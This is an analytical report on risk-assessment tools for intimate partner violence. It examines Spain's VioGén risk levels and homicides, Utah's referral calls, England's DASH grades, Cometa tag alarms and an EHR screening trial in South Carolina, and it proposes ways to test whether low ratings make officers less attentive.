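At the end of 2021, VioGén held about 590,000 closed cases and 69,000 under active follow-up. In 2026 the Guardia Civil arrested a man in Pedreña, in northern Spain, over the killing of his partner, Mercedes. She had never complained about him, but he had convictions for gender violence from 2011 and 2019 and had been in VioGén twice, and both cases were closed. Police had never assessed Mercedes's risk, so they had not underestimated it.

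### Why Spain abolished "no appreciable risk"

Until June 2025 the lowest of VioGén's five levels was "no appreciable risk". The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad says it removed this level to make the levels fit the detected risk more closely, and because the name did not match outcomes. It acknowledged that some women at this level later suffered assaults, a few of them serious.

The old level was meant to indicate the risk in the general population, without any specific additional factors. That definition fit poorly for a woman who had just reported her partner to the police. The new low level refers to the average risk among women who have suffered gender violence, taking account of some additional risk factors. For case management, police split low-risk cases by whether a court measure is in force.

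The available figures support the change. In the Madrid study, only three of the 211 women rated at no appreciable risk had made a new complaint after three months. By six months, 49 of the study's 407 women had done so. The form had rated 30 of them at some risk and 19 at no appreciable risk, so its sensitivity had fallen to 61.2%. Among women at the lowest level, 9% had made a new complaint, compared with 15% of the others.

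Interior Ministry figures in The Star are similar. About 8% of women at the lowest level, which the newspaper calls negligible risk, reported further harm, compared with 14% at low risk. In the larger study of 7,147 complaints, 9% of the women classed as not at risk also made new complaints. Martínez Garay describes that group as combining the two lowest levels, but the study's sensitivity and specificity imply that two thirds of all the women were classed as at risk. That is far too many to include only women at medium risk or above, so the 9% probably refers to the lowest level alone.

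A risk of about one in eleven is appreciable. A tired officer or a busy judge could easily have read the old label as a finding that the woman was safe.

Now that the levels are merged, however, an officer who sees only "low" can't tell which of the two earlier levels a woman would have been in. Those levels were badly named, but they separated women with an 8% rate of reported harm from women with a 14% rate. At the end of 2021, there were 31,472 active cases at no appreciable risk and 29,055 at low risk.

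### Women killed after a low rating

The Star, reprinting a New York Times investigation, reports that partners or former partners killed at least 247 women between 2007 and 2024 after police had assessed the women with VioGén. The ministry refused to disclose their risk levels, so the investigation used reports from a Spanish judicial agency. These gave levels for 98 women killed after an assessment, of whom 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk.

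Lobna Hemid's husband killed her seven weeks after VioGén rated her risk as low. Her neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had noticed signs of trouble, but both groups told the newspaper that police had not interviewed them. The police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. Better inquiries might have changed the answers on the form and therefore the risk level.

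A few days later she obtained a restraining order. According to her family and friends, her husband largely ignored it, moved into a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. The 2025 rules would have required a reassessment within 15 days of the first assessment, and a new full assessment once police learned of a breach. They would not have required regular checks on his compliance while she was still rated low risk.

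The evidence of reduced attention comes from Hemid's brother-in-law, Jesús Melguizo. He said that when he asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer told him the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". This is a relative's account of a lawyer's opinion about what officers would do, so it can't show how any officer behaved. But if Melguizo remembered it correctly, the low score may have done harm by discouraging the lawyer from asking the police to act, even if no officer was complacent.

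Stefany González Escarraman's case shows how a low risk level can influence a judge's decision. In 2016 she told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her and had thrown objects at her, one of which hit their three-year-old child. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and the recorded risk level was negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the VioGén level and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later.

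Her family won a judgment against the state in 2020. This is probably the Guardia Civil case that Del Pozo Pérez describes, in which officers recorded a lower risk level than the algorithm's. If so, The Star is wrong to attribute the final level to VioGén alone, and the judge relied partly on the officers' decision.

Other judges describe the level as less important. Nine of the 16 judges who specialise in violence against women in the Valencia region told Martínez Garay's team that they looked at the level but never treated it as decisive. Appeal judges in Cádiz have upheld restraining orders when the level was low and the police assessment was the only evidence so far. Hemid also obtained an order despite her low level. But judges may not notice how much a reassuring label affects them, and González Escarraman's judge gave the low level as a reason for the decision.

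Luz told the New York Times that police in her village in southern Spain repeatedly rated her risk as low because she was afraid and ashamed to tell them the full story. She knew some of the officers personally. After she began working with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme and police guarded her around the clock. An attentive officer might have helped her tell the full story sooner.

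Officers sometimes doubt a low level but still do not raise it far enough. Martínez Garay cites judicial reports of a woman killed in 2019 after an officer had raised her level from no appreciable risk to low, and of another killed in 2020 after an officer had raised hers from low to medium. Raising the level at all is unusual, because officers reportedly accept the software's result about 95% of the time.

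By one count, at least 55 women in Britain were killed after being graded standard or medium risk on DASH, which coincidentally matches the Spanish figure. Professionals set the DASH grade themselves, so these deaths show that human graders also put women who are later killed in the lower bands, not that an algorithm misled anyone.

### How many low-rated victims to expect

Men killed eight women in the Madrid region in 2025, according to Infobae (2026). Four of the women were in VioGén, all with low risk ratings. Miguel Ángel García Martín, the regional minister responsible for justice, said the system's algorithms do not work and asked the national government for an urgent review.

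Four out of four sounds damning until one looks at how many women are rated low. In March 2026, according to El País, 87,937 of the 103,461 active cases were at low risk, or 85%. If VioGén's levels had nothing to do with homicide, and the same share applied in Madrid, the chance that four victims would all be at low risk would be

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52.

So this would happen slightly more often than not. This does not show that the levels work, because the calculation assumes that they are useless. If women who are killed are less likely than other women to have a low rating, as the national figures suggest, four out of four is a less likely result. If the share with a low rating were 56%, as it was among the 98 reviewed victims, the chance would be about one in ten. Four deaths are too few to decide between these possibilities.

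Of the 98 women killed, 55 were at the two lowest risk levels and 43 were at medium risk or above. About 95% of active cases were at the two lowest levels in 2013–15, and about 87% at the end of 2021, so between 85 and 93 of the women would be expected there if the levels were unrelated to homicide. Relative to the number of active cases, women at the higher levels were roughly five to 15 times as likely to be killed as those at the two lowest.

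This comparison is rough because the active cases show risk levels at a single point in time, while the judicial reports may give a woman's first level or a later one. But the two lowest levels also accounted for 90% of first assessments in the Madrid study, so using first or later levels probably makes little difference.

A study by Santos Hermoso and González Álvarez, which Martínez Garay summarises, gives homicide rates for each risk level, based on the 81 women killed between 2007 and 2016 whose levels were known. The column headings in her table are wrong, so the columns here follow the only order that fits the published rates. The last column divides the average yearly number of killings by the average number of active cases in 2013–15, so it combines two periods.

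| Level | Average active cases, 2013–15 | Women killed, 2007–16 | Killings a year per 10,000 active cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appreciable | 43,809 | 40 | 0.9 |
| Low | 13,200 | 24 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 2,861 | 13 | 4.5 |
| High | 124 | 4 | 32 |
| Extreme | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The rate rises at every step up to high risk, although the figure for high risk is based on only four deaths. Police also gave women at the higher levels more protection, which may have prevented some killings and made the difference in danger look smaller than it was. Even so, 64 of the 81 women killed were at the two lowest levels, because almost all the women assessed were at those levels. Women rated low-risk can therefore be safer on average and still make up most of those killed.

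Preventing these deaths by rating more women as medium risk would take a lot of police resources. About 2.4 low-rated women were killed each year on average, out of roughly 13,200 active cases. Police would have had to give medium-level protection to some 5,500 women for every killing in that group, and the protection would not have prevented every killing. This is a reason to look for better information about individual women before moving the cut-off.

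The ministry told the New York Times that victims' risk levels do not give an accurate picture of VioGén, because some victims were killed more than a year after their first assessment and others by a different partner. The first point is weaker if the case was still open, because police should have reassessed the woman several times by then. If police had closed the case, that decision also needs examining. The second point is sound, because the rating concerned a different man.

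Correcting the British count in this way requires knowing what share of all DASH cases received a standard or medium grade. If that share was very high, 55 deaths could be fewer than chance would produce. If it was close to half, the same number could indicate a serious problem with the grading.

### Low levels and women born abroad

An average for all women can hide a group for whom a low risk level is less reliable. Martínez Garay's team found that, relative to population, women born outside Spain were about five times as likely as Spanish-born women to be killed after making a complaint. Part of this gap arises because they are more likely to be in VioGén. Comparing deaths with active cases instead of population removes that part.

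Between 2015 and 2021, men killed 43 Spanish-born women and 41 women born abroad after an earlier complaint. The system held an average of about 41,900 active cases of Spanish-born women and 17,000 of women born abroad. That is 1.5 deaths a year per 10,000 active cases for Spanish-born women and 3.4 for women born abroad. Yet a slightly smaller share of the women born abroad were rated at medium risk or above, 8.6% compared with 10.3%. The numbers of deaths are small, and some may have involved closed cases, but a more than twofold difference in rates needs explaining.

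The ministry told the Valencia team that country of origin carries no weight in the formula because it does not help predict repeat violence. It supplied data on about 32,500 assessments from 2019, with a year's follow-up. New incidents were recorded for 18% of the Spanish-born women but only 9% of the women born abroad.

The team suspects that some women in the second group suffered new violence and did not report it. A woman without legal residence may fear deportation, and her partner may lose his residence permit if she complains again. If violence did go unreported, the formula's designers have been counting some victims as safe, and a test based on new complaints would wrongly support that count. This problem affects the homicide figures less, because few killings go unrecorded.

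### The 194 closed cases

In the study of 7,147 complaints, the rate of repeat violence was 13.6% for protected women and 38.7% for the 194 women without protection. The Valencia team took the difference as evidence that VioGén's measures work, but warned that the unprotected group was small. How the researchers selected that group is a bigger problem than its size.

According to Martínez Garay, police had closed all 194 cases and reopened them more than three months later because of a new complaint. The sample therefore included only women who had come back to the police.

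The description also seems hard to reconcile with the result. If a new complaint had reopened every case, the repeat rate should have been 100%. The 38.7%, or 75 women, must count something narrower, such as further violence after the reopening or new complaints within the study's ten-month follow-up. Neither would give the rate of repeat violence among all the women whose cases police had closed.

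Calculating that rate requires the total number of cases police had closed. If they had closed 2,000 similar cases and 194 of the women had returned, the rate would be 9.7%, lower than in the protected group. If they had closed only 400, it would be 48.5%. The published comparison is compatible with either of these invented totals.

Excluding the first three months is also a problem, because more than half of all new complaints in the main study came in that period. The two groups probably differed in other ways too. Police could close a case because the woman had refused protection, they could not find her, or the man was in prison, and each of these situations carries a different risk.

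Government figures reported in The Star show repeat attacks falling from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. The newspaper presents this as a change over time, but the figures are so close to 38.7% and 13.6% that they may come from the same comparison. If so, they are not independent evidence that protection works.

Protection may still prevent a good deal of violence. A better test would follow every woman with the same score from the day of her first assessment, including those who never returned, and compare similar cases with and without protection. This would measure the effect of losing protection, but not whether a reassuring rating makes officers less attentive, because no officer follows a case once police have closed it.

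### How to test whether a low level makes officers less attentive

Some loss of attention is intended, because VioGén's designers wanted police to concentrate on the most urgent cases. Police also have too few officers to do otherwise. Francisco Javier Curto, a Guardia Civil commander in Seville, told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive there every day. A police union said some officers look after more than 100 women, and Infobae reports an average of one protection officer for every 100 women in Madrid.

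An officer with a heavy workload may ration time by ringing low-rated women last, even while worrying about several of them. The officer is complacent only if they discount something alarming because the rating is low. The women may receive the same poor service in both cases, but more staff would help only with rationing.

None of the Spanish studies and cases described here separates the effect of reduced protection from that of reduced attention. The studies count new complaints and deaths, which depend on the man's behaviour, the woman's willingness to report, the protection the rules provide and officers' attention. Hemid's case comes closest to separating them, but it relies on a conversation with a lawyer.

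Comparing women just below and just above the cut-off for medium risk would not be enough to show that low scores make officers complacent, even if researchers counted only work that the rules did not require. Officers must interview medium-risk women in person, and may then make extra calls because of something a woman said. Officers with low-risk cases would not have had that conversation, so they might do less voluntary work without being complacent.

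The lowest level, "no appreciable risk", has been abolished, and women whose answers would once have put them there are now labelled "low". Researchers could also compare how much officers did for these women before and after the change. But the ministry introduced new rules and new software at the same time, so any improvement could have several causes.

An experiment with invented cases would avoid these problems. Researchers could give officers the same file, containing a message from a woman saying her former husband has been waiting outside her work and a link to an old complaint in which she described an attempted strangulation. One group would see a low risk level, another a medium level and a third no level. All the officers would learn that colleagues had already arranged the compulsory measures.

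The researchers would record whether officers opened the old complaint, how soon they proposed to ring her back and whether they asked for a reassessment. If officers who saw a low level did less than those who saw none, the label would have reduced their attention, since everything else was the same. The group shown a medium level would be used to test whether a higher rating increases it. If 60% of officers who saw no level opened the old complaint and 50% of those who saw a low level did, the trial would need about 385 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

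Officers may be more careful in an experiment than on a busy night, so police could follow the experiment with a trial on duty. In half of the participating stations, chosen at random, whoever first answers a woman's call or message would not see her VioGén level until they had written down how urgent the call or message was. Colleagues would continue with all compulsory measures, and no woman would lose protection. The trial would compare the two groups of stations on how quickly officers responded to women rated as low risk and how often they reassessed them after new information.

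Running the trial on both quiet and busy shifts would help distinguish complacency from rationing. If women rated low-risk waited longer only when the station was busy, lack of staff would be the more likely cause. If hiding the risk level from officers shortened these women's wait even on quiet shifts, the officers had probably been too reassured by low ratings.

Inspectors could also learn from existing files if they compared women who were killed with similar women who survived. They would need to read the files with the outcome removed, because a missed phone call seems much more significant to someone who knows that the caller died a week later. They would then count how often officers failed to reassess the risk after receiving new information. The 2025 rules require that reassessment at every risk level, so weaker requirements could not explain a higher failure rate in low-risk cases.

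## High-risk alerts that bring little or no action

Of the 102,112 active cases in VioGén in April 2026, only 1,023 were rated high risk and 22 extreme, according to El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad*. Even with so few women rated this high, an alert may not bring a quick response. The person who should act may never see it, or may not believe it. An officer may believe it but not pass it on, or everyone may agree that the woman is in danger but have nobody to send.

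### Utah's missing phone calls

Since 2023, Utah law has required police to ask 11 questions that screen for the risk of homicide by a partner. They cover topics such as the suspect's access to guns, earlier threats and any history of choking. If the answers indicate high danger, the officer must refer the victim to a domestic violence organisation. The law's supporters expected the officer to phone an advocate (a confidential support worker) from the scene.

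That call usually does not happen. The organisations received 6,458 high-risk referrals from police in the year to June 2026, according to Utah Domestic Violence Coalition figures reported by the Utah broadcaster KSL. About 28% included a call from the scene. In the other 4,650 or so, the advocates learned by email that an officer had identified a woman in serious danger.

The law allows this because it asks only for a "referral". Erin Jemison, the coalition's policy director, recalled a legislative attorney explaining that statutes usually aren't more specific than that. The law's sponsor, Senator Todd Weiler, mistakenly remembered it as requiring a phone call. Officers must enter the assessment in a state portal, right away or "as soon as practicable", and the portal emails the local organisation.

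They do not have to enter the victim's phone number. Ashley Daniels, an advocate at a crisis centre in Ogden, said the number is missing from the vast majority of the entries her centre receives. Her colleagues then know that someone nearby is in danger but cannot ring her. Even when they have a number, strict privacy laws limit what they can do. Daniels worries about how it affects a woman to be told that someone will be in touch and then hear nothing, since her abuser may have told her all along that nobody would help.

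The tool is a questionnaire, and the officer who asks the questions is also supposed to make the call afterwards. The figures therefore show a failed handover and don't measure distrust of an algorithm. Some officers have no work phone, and others work where mobile coverage is poor. A researcher told state lawmakers that some places had "unenthusiastic participation", and Weiler thought some officers see the assessment as more paperwork.

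The 28% figure does not measure how many women got help, since advocates may have reached some of the others later. Some women may have turned down the call, and the published figures do not separate them from women whom the officer never offered it. Local relations also matter. In Ogden, police and the crisis centre are in daily contact, and a police captain there said the handover lets officers concentrate on their own job.

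Weiler wants calls in closer to two thirds of cases but doubts that a law can compel them where there is no phone signal. A compulsory field for a safe phone number would avoid this problem, because officers can write down a number without a signal. Utah had ten intimate partner homicides in 2025, down from 14 in 2024. In six of the ten, police had previously carried out an assessment involving the same perpetrator. The state could also check how many of those assessments showed high danger and whether an advocate ever spoke to the victim.

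### VioGén's homicide warning

In Spain, VioGén's H-scale can raise a woman's risk level because of the risk of homicide. A "special relevance" notice can take a warning from the police form to the judge without anyone making a phone call.

The warning rests on weaker evidence than its published accuracy suggests. In *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain*, López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues (2021) built the scale from 2,000 complaints chosen at random from late 2016 and 159 records of women killed between 2006 and 2018. They chose the indicators by comparing the homicides with 600 of the complaints. They then combined the same homicides with the other 1,400 complaints, built the scale on 60% of that group and tested it on the rest.

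The test group had about 64 homicides and 559 other cases. With the published sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 60%, the scale would have given about 54 correct warnings and 224 false ones, which matches its positive predictive value of 19%. The test was not fully independent because the indicators had already been selected using all 159 homicides.

A bigger problem is that the forms were completed differently for the two groups. Only 27.6% of the women killed had ever complained about the man. For the others, trained professionals filled in a form after the death, using what homicide review teams had found. In the comparison cases, officers had filled it in after the woman herself complained. A team investigating a killing is more likely than an officer taking a complaint to discover that the man had debts or had threatened suicide.

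Those two indicators have the strongest links to homicide. The odds of a recorded suicide threat were eight times as high among the women killed as in the comparison group, and the odds of economic or work problems were six times as high. The odds of physical violence were only a third as high, which probably reflects how the groups differed. Everyone in the comparison group had gone to the police, often because of an assault, and most of the women killed had not. The scale may therefore partly distinguish women who complained from women who didn't, which doesn't help at a police station, where every woman has complained. Its accuracy there is probably lower than the published figures.

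About 9% of Málaga's active cases carried the notice in October 2026. A scale with 60% specificity would flag around 40% of cases, or more than 2,000 in Málaga, so the notice must have stricter criteria than the published cut-off.

The published national figure for cases with this notice is about 11,000, but it is unclear whether that counts active cases or new ones. Active cases fit better, because about 9% of active cases in Málaga carry the notice, and the same share of the 107,000 women under police follow-up would be about 9,600. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) put the total number of cases since 2007 at almost 900,000, up from about 659,000 at the end of 2021, so roughly 60,000 new cases arrive each year. If 11,000 of those carried the notice, the share would be 18%. The share among active cases should then be even higher, because supervised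 closure keeps these cases open longer, but in Málaga it is only about 9%. However, this comparison relies on a single province, so it isn't conclusive.

There is very little evidence on what judges do with the notice. Judges told Martínez Garay's team that VioGén's result was never decisive, but they were talking about the risk level, not the notice. A judge who gives little weight to a "medium" rating might still take a warning of homicide seriously. A judge might also use the notice to justify detaining the man, which carries its own dangers.

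The assessment the notice recommends seems hard to get. Forensic doctors completed 117 forms for judges in the year to March 2022, very few if thousands of cases carried the notice. Doctors can also assess women in other ways, so the true number of assessments was probably higher. In October 2026, Bolaños reported in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist. Spain's chief prosecutor for violence against women told her that VioGén 2 was a good tool and that resources were barely sufficient. Even a judge who believes the notice and orders the assessment may well have to wait for it.

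### Too few officers to respond

Madrid has one protection officer for every 100 women. Laura Madrugador, who works in a specialist National Police unit and represents the police union JUPOL, told El Español that the busiest provinces have the same ratio, and that the job becomes impossible if two women call at once.

With the national mix of risk levels, an officer responsible for 100 women would have about 85 at low risk, 14 at medium and one at high. According to El Español, officers contact women at low risk every 60 days, those at medium risk every 30 and those at high risk every seven. That would mean about 120 contacts in 60 days, or nearly three every working day. Patrols, court escorts, reassessments and urgent calls add to this workload and make it hard to manage.

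Permanent protection for a woman rated at extreme risk, with one officer at a time, takes 168 hours a week. If each officer works 37.5 hours, that requires at least five officers, without allowing for holidays or illness. A small station can provide this only by taking officers away from other women, so a proper response to one alert may cause a poor response to several others. The president of a victims' association also told El Español that the specialist units work from Monday to Friday, and that a woman who files a complaint at the weekend sees an officer without that training.

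A woman may have no officer beside her because she declined an escort, rather than because police lacked staff. Tulia, a 64-year-old woman from the Fuensanta district of Córdoba, filed a complaint against her former husband one Saturday in spring 2026. VioGén rated her at medium risk, and a judge ordered him to stay 500 metres away from her. She declined a police escort home and another to Monday's court hearing. He killed her on the landing of their building an hour before the hearing. Because police had offered her protection, her death shouldn't be counted as an ignored alert. There are still questions about how the officers explained the danger to her, and why neither the prosecutor nor her lawyer asked for him to be held in custody.

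### Whether a high DASH grade reduces later violence

In England, police are supposed to refer a woman with a high DASH grade to a multi-agency risk assessment conference (MARAC), where police, housing, health and other services agree on a plan for her. The plan may include a safer home, help with a restraining order or support with benefits. Women whom officers grade standard or medium do not get this help.

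Black, Grogger and colleagues (2023), in *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, tested whether the process reduces violence. They used Greater Manchester Police data on 154,102 incidents between heterosexual partners or former partners from April 2014 to July 2018. They measured whether the same two people had another incident within a year that was reported to police and involved an injury or a sexual offence. Officers had graded 9% of the incidents high, and police had sought criminal charges in 12%.

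A simple comparison makes the high grade look harmful, because officers give it to women who are already in more danger. The researchers therefore estimated each case's probability *p* of receiving a high grade, using the DASH answers, injuries, drug and alcohol use, both people's history with the police, and the attending officer's grading habits. They gave each case without a high grade the weight *p* / (1 − *p*), so a case with an even chance of a high grade counts as one and a case with a 10% chance counts as a ninth. The weighted comparison group closely resembles the high-risk group on everything the researchers could measure. They used the same method for charges.

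| | New violence with it | New violence without it | Estimated effect after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High DASH grade | 16.5% | 12.6% | 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower, indistinguishable from zero |
| Criminal charges | 11.3% | 13.2% | 5 to 6 percentage points lower |

Charges cut new violence by roughly 40%, while the high-risk grade made no measurable difference. In the comparison with the best-matched groups, the plausible range for the grade's effect runs from about 1.9 percentage points less violence to 1.3 points more, so the effect is unlikely to be even half as large as that of charges.

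Black and colleagues had no record of which services each woman received, so their findings do not show that professionals ignored the high grades. A woman may have received no services, or a full package that did not stop her abuser. The researchers could evaluate only the whole process, from the grade onwards.

The study may also have missed some benefit. A woman with a support worker may be more willing to ring the police when he attacks her again, and every such call is recorded as a failure. If officers gave high grades partly because of something the database does not record, such as the man's manner at the door, the high-risk women were in more danger than the women they were matched with. That would fit the finding that women with a high grade but no charges suffered slightly more new violence than similar women with neither a high grade nor charges. The study also can't show whether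 the process prevents the worst attacks, because grievous bodily harm made up only about 1% of the cases, too few to study separately, and the outcome measure included black eyes and grazes.

Some of the fall in violence linked to charges could come from women leaving, rather than from the charges themselves. Police are more likely to charge a man if the victim will give a statement, and a woman who does so may also be more willing to leave him.

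A rough estimate from the study's sample sizes is that police sought charges in about 5,700 of the 13,829 cases that officers graded high risk, or 41%, compared with 9% of the rest. The grade did not necessarily cause the difference, since an injury makes both a high grade and charges more likely. But police did not seek charges, which seem to have worked, in nearly six out of ten high-risk cases. In many of these, they may have lacked evidence, or the incident may not have been a crime.

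The DASH answers could help police decide where to look harder for evidence. Charges reduced new violence most when the victim had answered "yes" to at least seven questions and the man had more than one recent accusation of a domestic abuse crime. In that group, the reduction was 13 percentage points, and more than 18 in the fifth of the data held back as a check. When both signs were low, it was one or two points. The researchers found no similar group of women for whom the high grade reliably helped.

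### Alarms from electronic tags

Police work on partner violence comes closest to the conditions for alert fatigue when a single control room receives thousands of alarms from offenders' electronic tags. Risk levels, by contrast, arrive one at a time, after an officer completes a form. A tag alarm follows from a rule about where a man is and whether his tag is working, not from a prediction.

Spain's system, Cometa, belongs to the Equality Ministry. Carmen Martínez Perza, the government's delegate against gender violence, described it to the Congreso de los Diputados (2025), the lower house of parliament. A man under a court order wears a bracelet and carries a smartphone, and the woman carries a smartphone and a panic button. He may not enter fixed zones, such as the area around her home, or a moving zone around her. If he enters one or tampers with the equipment, an alarm sounds in the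 control room. Staff ring the woman to check on her, contact the police if necessary and ring the man.

Spain's electronic tags for abusers generate about 74,800 alerts a month, according to the ministry figure in Infobae's *Igualdad defiende que las pulseras antimaltrato operan en la actualidad "sin incidencias"* (2026). With 4,021 men wearing tags in June 2026, that is around 19 alerts per man per month. OKDIARIO's *Las pulseras antimaltrato registran hasta cinco fallos distintos* quotes a report by Spain's ombudsman that put the figure for September 2025 at about 1,700 a day, or 51,000 a month. If the two counts use the same definition, alerts rose by almost half while the number of women in the system hardly changed.

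The ministry says staff must follow the protocol for every alert and report it to the court. If each alert took five minutes (a made-up figure for illustration), the monthly total would keep eight or nine people busy around the clock. Cometa workers told Antena 3 Noticias that daily alerts rose from 15 to more than 200 after the ministry changed the devices in 2024 (*España, investigada por un posible fraude en la compra de pulseras antimaltrato*). Those numbers are far too low for the whole system, so they may be per worker.

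Nobody has published the share of alarms that are false. The ombudsman blames poor phone coverage, location errors and weak batteries, among other faults, for constant false alarms that set off emergency procedures needlessly. But it isn't obvious which alarms should count as false. If a bracelet loses its signal in a mountain village, the man may be nowhere near the woman, but nobody knows where he is. In the complaint the ombudsman considered most significant, a man had tampered with his bracelet to make the woman's device keep sounding. Judges had the bracelet replaced, and he did it again. An operator who had learned to dismiss tampering alerts would have missed that he was using the alarm to frighten her.

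Hospital researchers often measure alert fatigue by how many alerts doctors override. The Cometa figures cover alerts but not responses, so we can't tell from them whether staff have become slower or less careful. OKDIARIO, a news site very hostile to the government, quotes directly from two court orders about individual cases. One, in its article *Igualdad perdió el rastro de un acusado de maltrato durante 16 días*, concerns a man who was separated from his bracelet from 20 April to 6 May 2024. Control-room staff had seen the alert and tried to act on it. They logged the separation and rang him, but he did not answer. The article does not say whether police went to look for him, which was the step that mattered. A court later convicted him of two breaches of his order.

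The other case suggests no fatigue, because the judge treated the accumulated incidents as a reason to act. Cometa had reported about 100 incidents with one man's tag in ten months, more than half of them breakages or tampering. His lawyer argued that nearly all were accidental. The judge replied that the court could not ignore so many incidents and sent the man to prison to await trial, according to OKDIARIO's *Igualdad registra «más de 50 roturas y manipulaciones» de la pulsera*.

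Judges often receive a record of the alarm but not of the response, which they currently have to request separately. Antena 3 Noticias' *La Audiencia de Málaga alerta de que persisten los fallos* reported that in July 2026 the provincial court in Málaga asked Cometa to send, with each possible breach, an account of what staff had done to locate the man and the woman. The same records would allow a proper test for alert fatigue, by comparing how quickly the same operators respond on quiet and busy shifts. Comparing 2023 with 2024 would be less useful, because the new devices changed both the number and the quality of the alerts.

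### When no alarm sounds

In many of the failures that the Spanish press blames on Cometa, there was no alarm for anyone to ignore. On 11 November 2025 the system failed from 4.30 am until 5.25 pm, and staff could not get into the platform, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno multa con 25.200 euros a Vodafone por los fallos* (2026). About 900 alerts would normally have come in during that time. The equality minister, Ana Redondo, told the Congreso de los Diputados (2025) that a routine security update had slowed the servers and created a queue of unprocessed messages. Panic buttons, phone lines and the short-range Bluetooth alarms kept working, she said, and the ministry warned the women and the police.

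In August 2026 a man travelled from Madrid to a town in Andalusia and turned up drunk at his former partner's home. One of the children opened the door. She fled with the children and rang the police, who arrested him and found that his bracelet had not worked for 25 days. Officers responsible for protecting her told El Español that they had received no alert for this reason (*Un maltratador se planta en casa de su víctima y ella avisa*, 2026). The missing proximity alarm was a technical failure. Whether staff also failed depends on whether the control room had any sign during those 25 days that the bracelet was dead. In the 2024 case, the control room did know that the man was no longer with his bracelet.

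Control-room staff had been reporting such problems for some time. At a meeting in December 2024, they described women and offenders crossing paths without any alarm, according to a Court of Auditors report quoted in El Español's *Cuentas pone en entredicho la gestión de Ana Redondo con pulseras antimaltrato* (2026). The ministry and its contractors were slow to deal with the danger. The auditors found serious faults for almost all of the 2023–26 contract but considered them resolved, and the ministry says the system now works normally. However, the Málaga court, in July 2026, and the police officers who spoke to El Español in November said that errors continued.

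A separate fault affected evidence rather than alarms. When new contractors took over in 2024, courts could not obtain some of the older location data. Auditors counted 123 unanswered court requests, Infobae's *El Tribunal de Cuentas ve "graves deficiencias" en los contratos de pulseras* (2026) reported. Prosecutors first wrote of many dropped cases and acquittals, then said in the Fiscalía General del Estado's *Aclaraciones de la Fiscalía sobre los dispositivos de control a agresores* (2025) that the devices had worked throughout and the women had been safe. But even when an alarm brings the police in time, the case may still be dropped or end in acquittal if no one can later prove in court where the man was.

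The faults have made some professionals wary of the tags, which is the clearest sign in Spain of distrust in an alert system. El Español's *Igualdad renovó el contrato de las pulseras pese a los fallos* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which prosecutors noted a continuing reluctance to use the tags. Madrugador said that some judges would rather jail a man before trial than tag him, because the tags cause problems.

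That preference complicates the ministry's best argument for the system, that nobody has killed a woman while she carried a Cometa device. At the old rate for medium-risk cases, 4.5 killings a year per 10,000, there would be about two deaths a year among 4,700 women, so several years without any would be impressive. But if judges send the most dangerous men to prison, the men who wear the tags are already less dangerous, and imprisonment explains part of the absence of deaths.

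## Screening prompts and risk alerts in clinics and hospitals

Police use their risk tools after someone has reported violence. An abused woman who visits a clinic has usually come about something else, such as back pain or a repeat prescription, and staff may not know that her partner hits her. Software can remind staff to ask every patient in a group about violence, for example all women under 50, regardless of each patient's own risk. It can also issue a predictive alert, which uses a model to flag a particular patient as possibly being abused. Almost all the evidence on partner violence from working clinics concerns reminders, so evidence on how clinicians respond to predictive alerts has to come from related problems, mainly suicide and child abuse.

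### The South Carolina trial

Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence*, tested a reminder covering women aged 18 to 49 in 15 family medicine clinics around Charleston, South Carolina, from October 2020 to March 2023. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all the clinics started without the reminder and three groups of five switched to it on different dates, in random order.

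Once a year, a reminder appeared in a menu on the medical assistant's screen, without blocking other work. Clicking it turned the examination room's computer into a questionnaire terminal. The assistant sent any other adult out of the room, and the woman answered three questions alone, about whether someone at home had hurt her in the past year, whether she felt safe in her current relationship and whether a former partner was making her feel unsafe. A worrying answer brought up the Danger Assessment-5, five more questions about the risk of severe injury or death. The doctor then got a pop-up that blocked the screen and led to a form with suggested questions and referral options. The whole system used fixed rules, with no learned model.

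The clinics kept using their existing checklist for nurses alongside the new system. Nurses used their own judgement to tick items such as unexplained injuries or suspected neglect. Lenert and colleagues call this "oral screening", but the nurses did not ask standard questions.

Screening by either method rose from 45.2% of visits without the reminder to 65.3% with it. The project's final report, Lenert and Rheingold's *EHR-based screening and intervention for intimate partner violence*, gives totals for each method, so the increase can be broken down by method.

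| | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 22,730 | 34,157 |
| Nurse completed the checklist | 45.2% | 55.0% |
| Woman completed only the private questionnaire | not available | 10.3% |
| Any screening | 45.2% | 65.3% |

About half of the increase came from nurses completing the old checklist more often. That checklist identified nine of 17,433 women in the whole study, so completing it more often did very little to find abuse. Women answered the private questionnaire in 28.4% of the visits where it was due, which is a better measure of how often they had a real chance to tell someone. The share of women who ever answered it was probably higher, because the reminder stayed on for each woman until she answered.

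The questionnaire identified 130 of 8,895 women (1.5%), compared with 0.05% for the checklist. The two were not separate randomised groups, and many women must have been in both, because the groups total 26,328 women and the clinics saw only about 19,700. The trial paper is also inconsistent about whether a nurse's tick for fearful or withdrawn behaviour counted as a positive result. Neither problem could plausibly explain a nearly thirtyfold difference. But the difference shows the benefit of asking women rather than not asking them, and a nurse who asked the same three questions in private might have done as well as the computer.

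Even the private questionnaire probably missed most abused women, since 5.9% of American women report partner violence in a given year. When asked whether anyone at home had hurt them, 90 women said yes and 54 preferred not to say. When asked about former partners, 68 said yes and 63 preferred not to say. Declining to answer did not count as a positive result.

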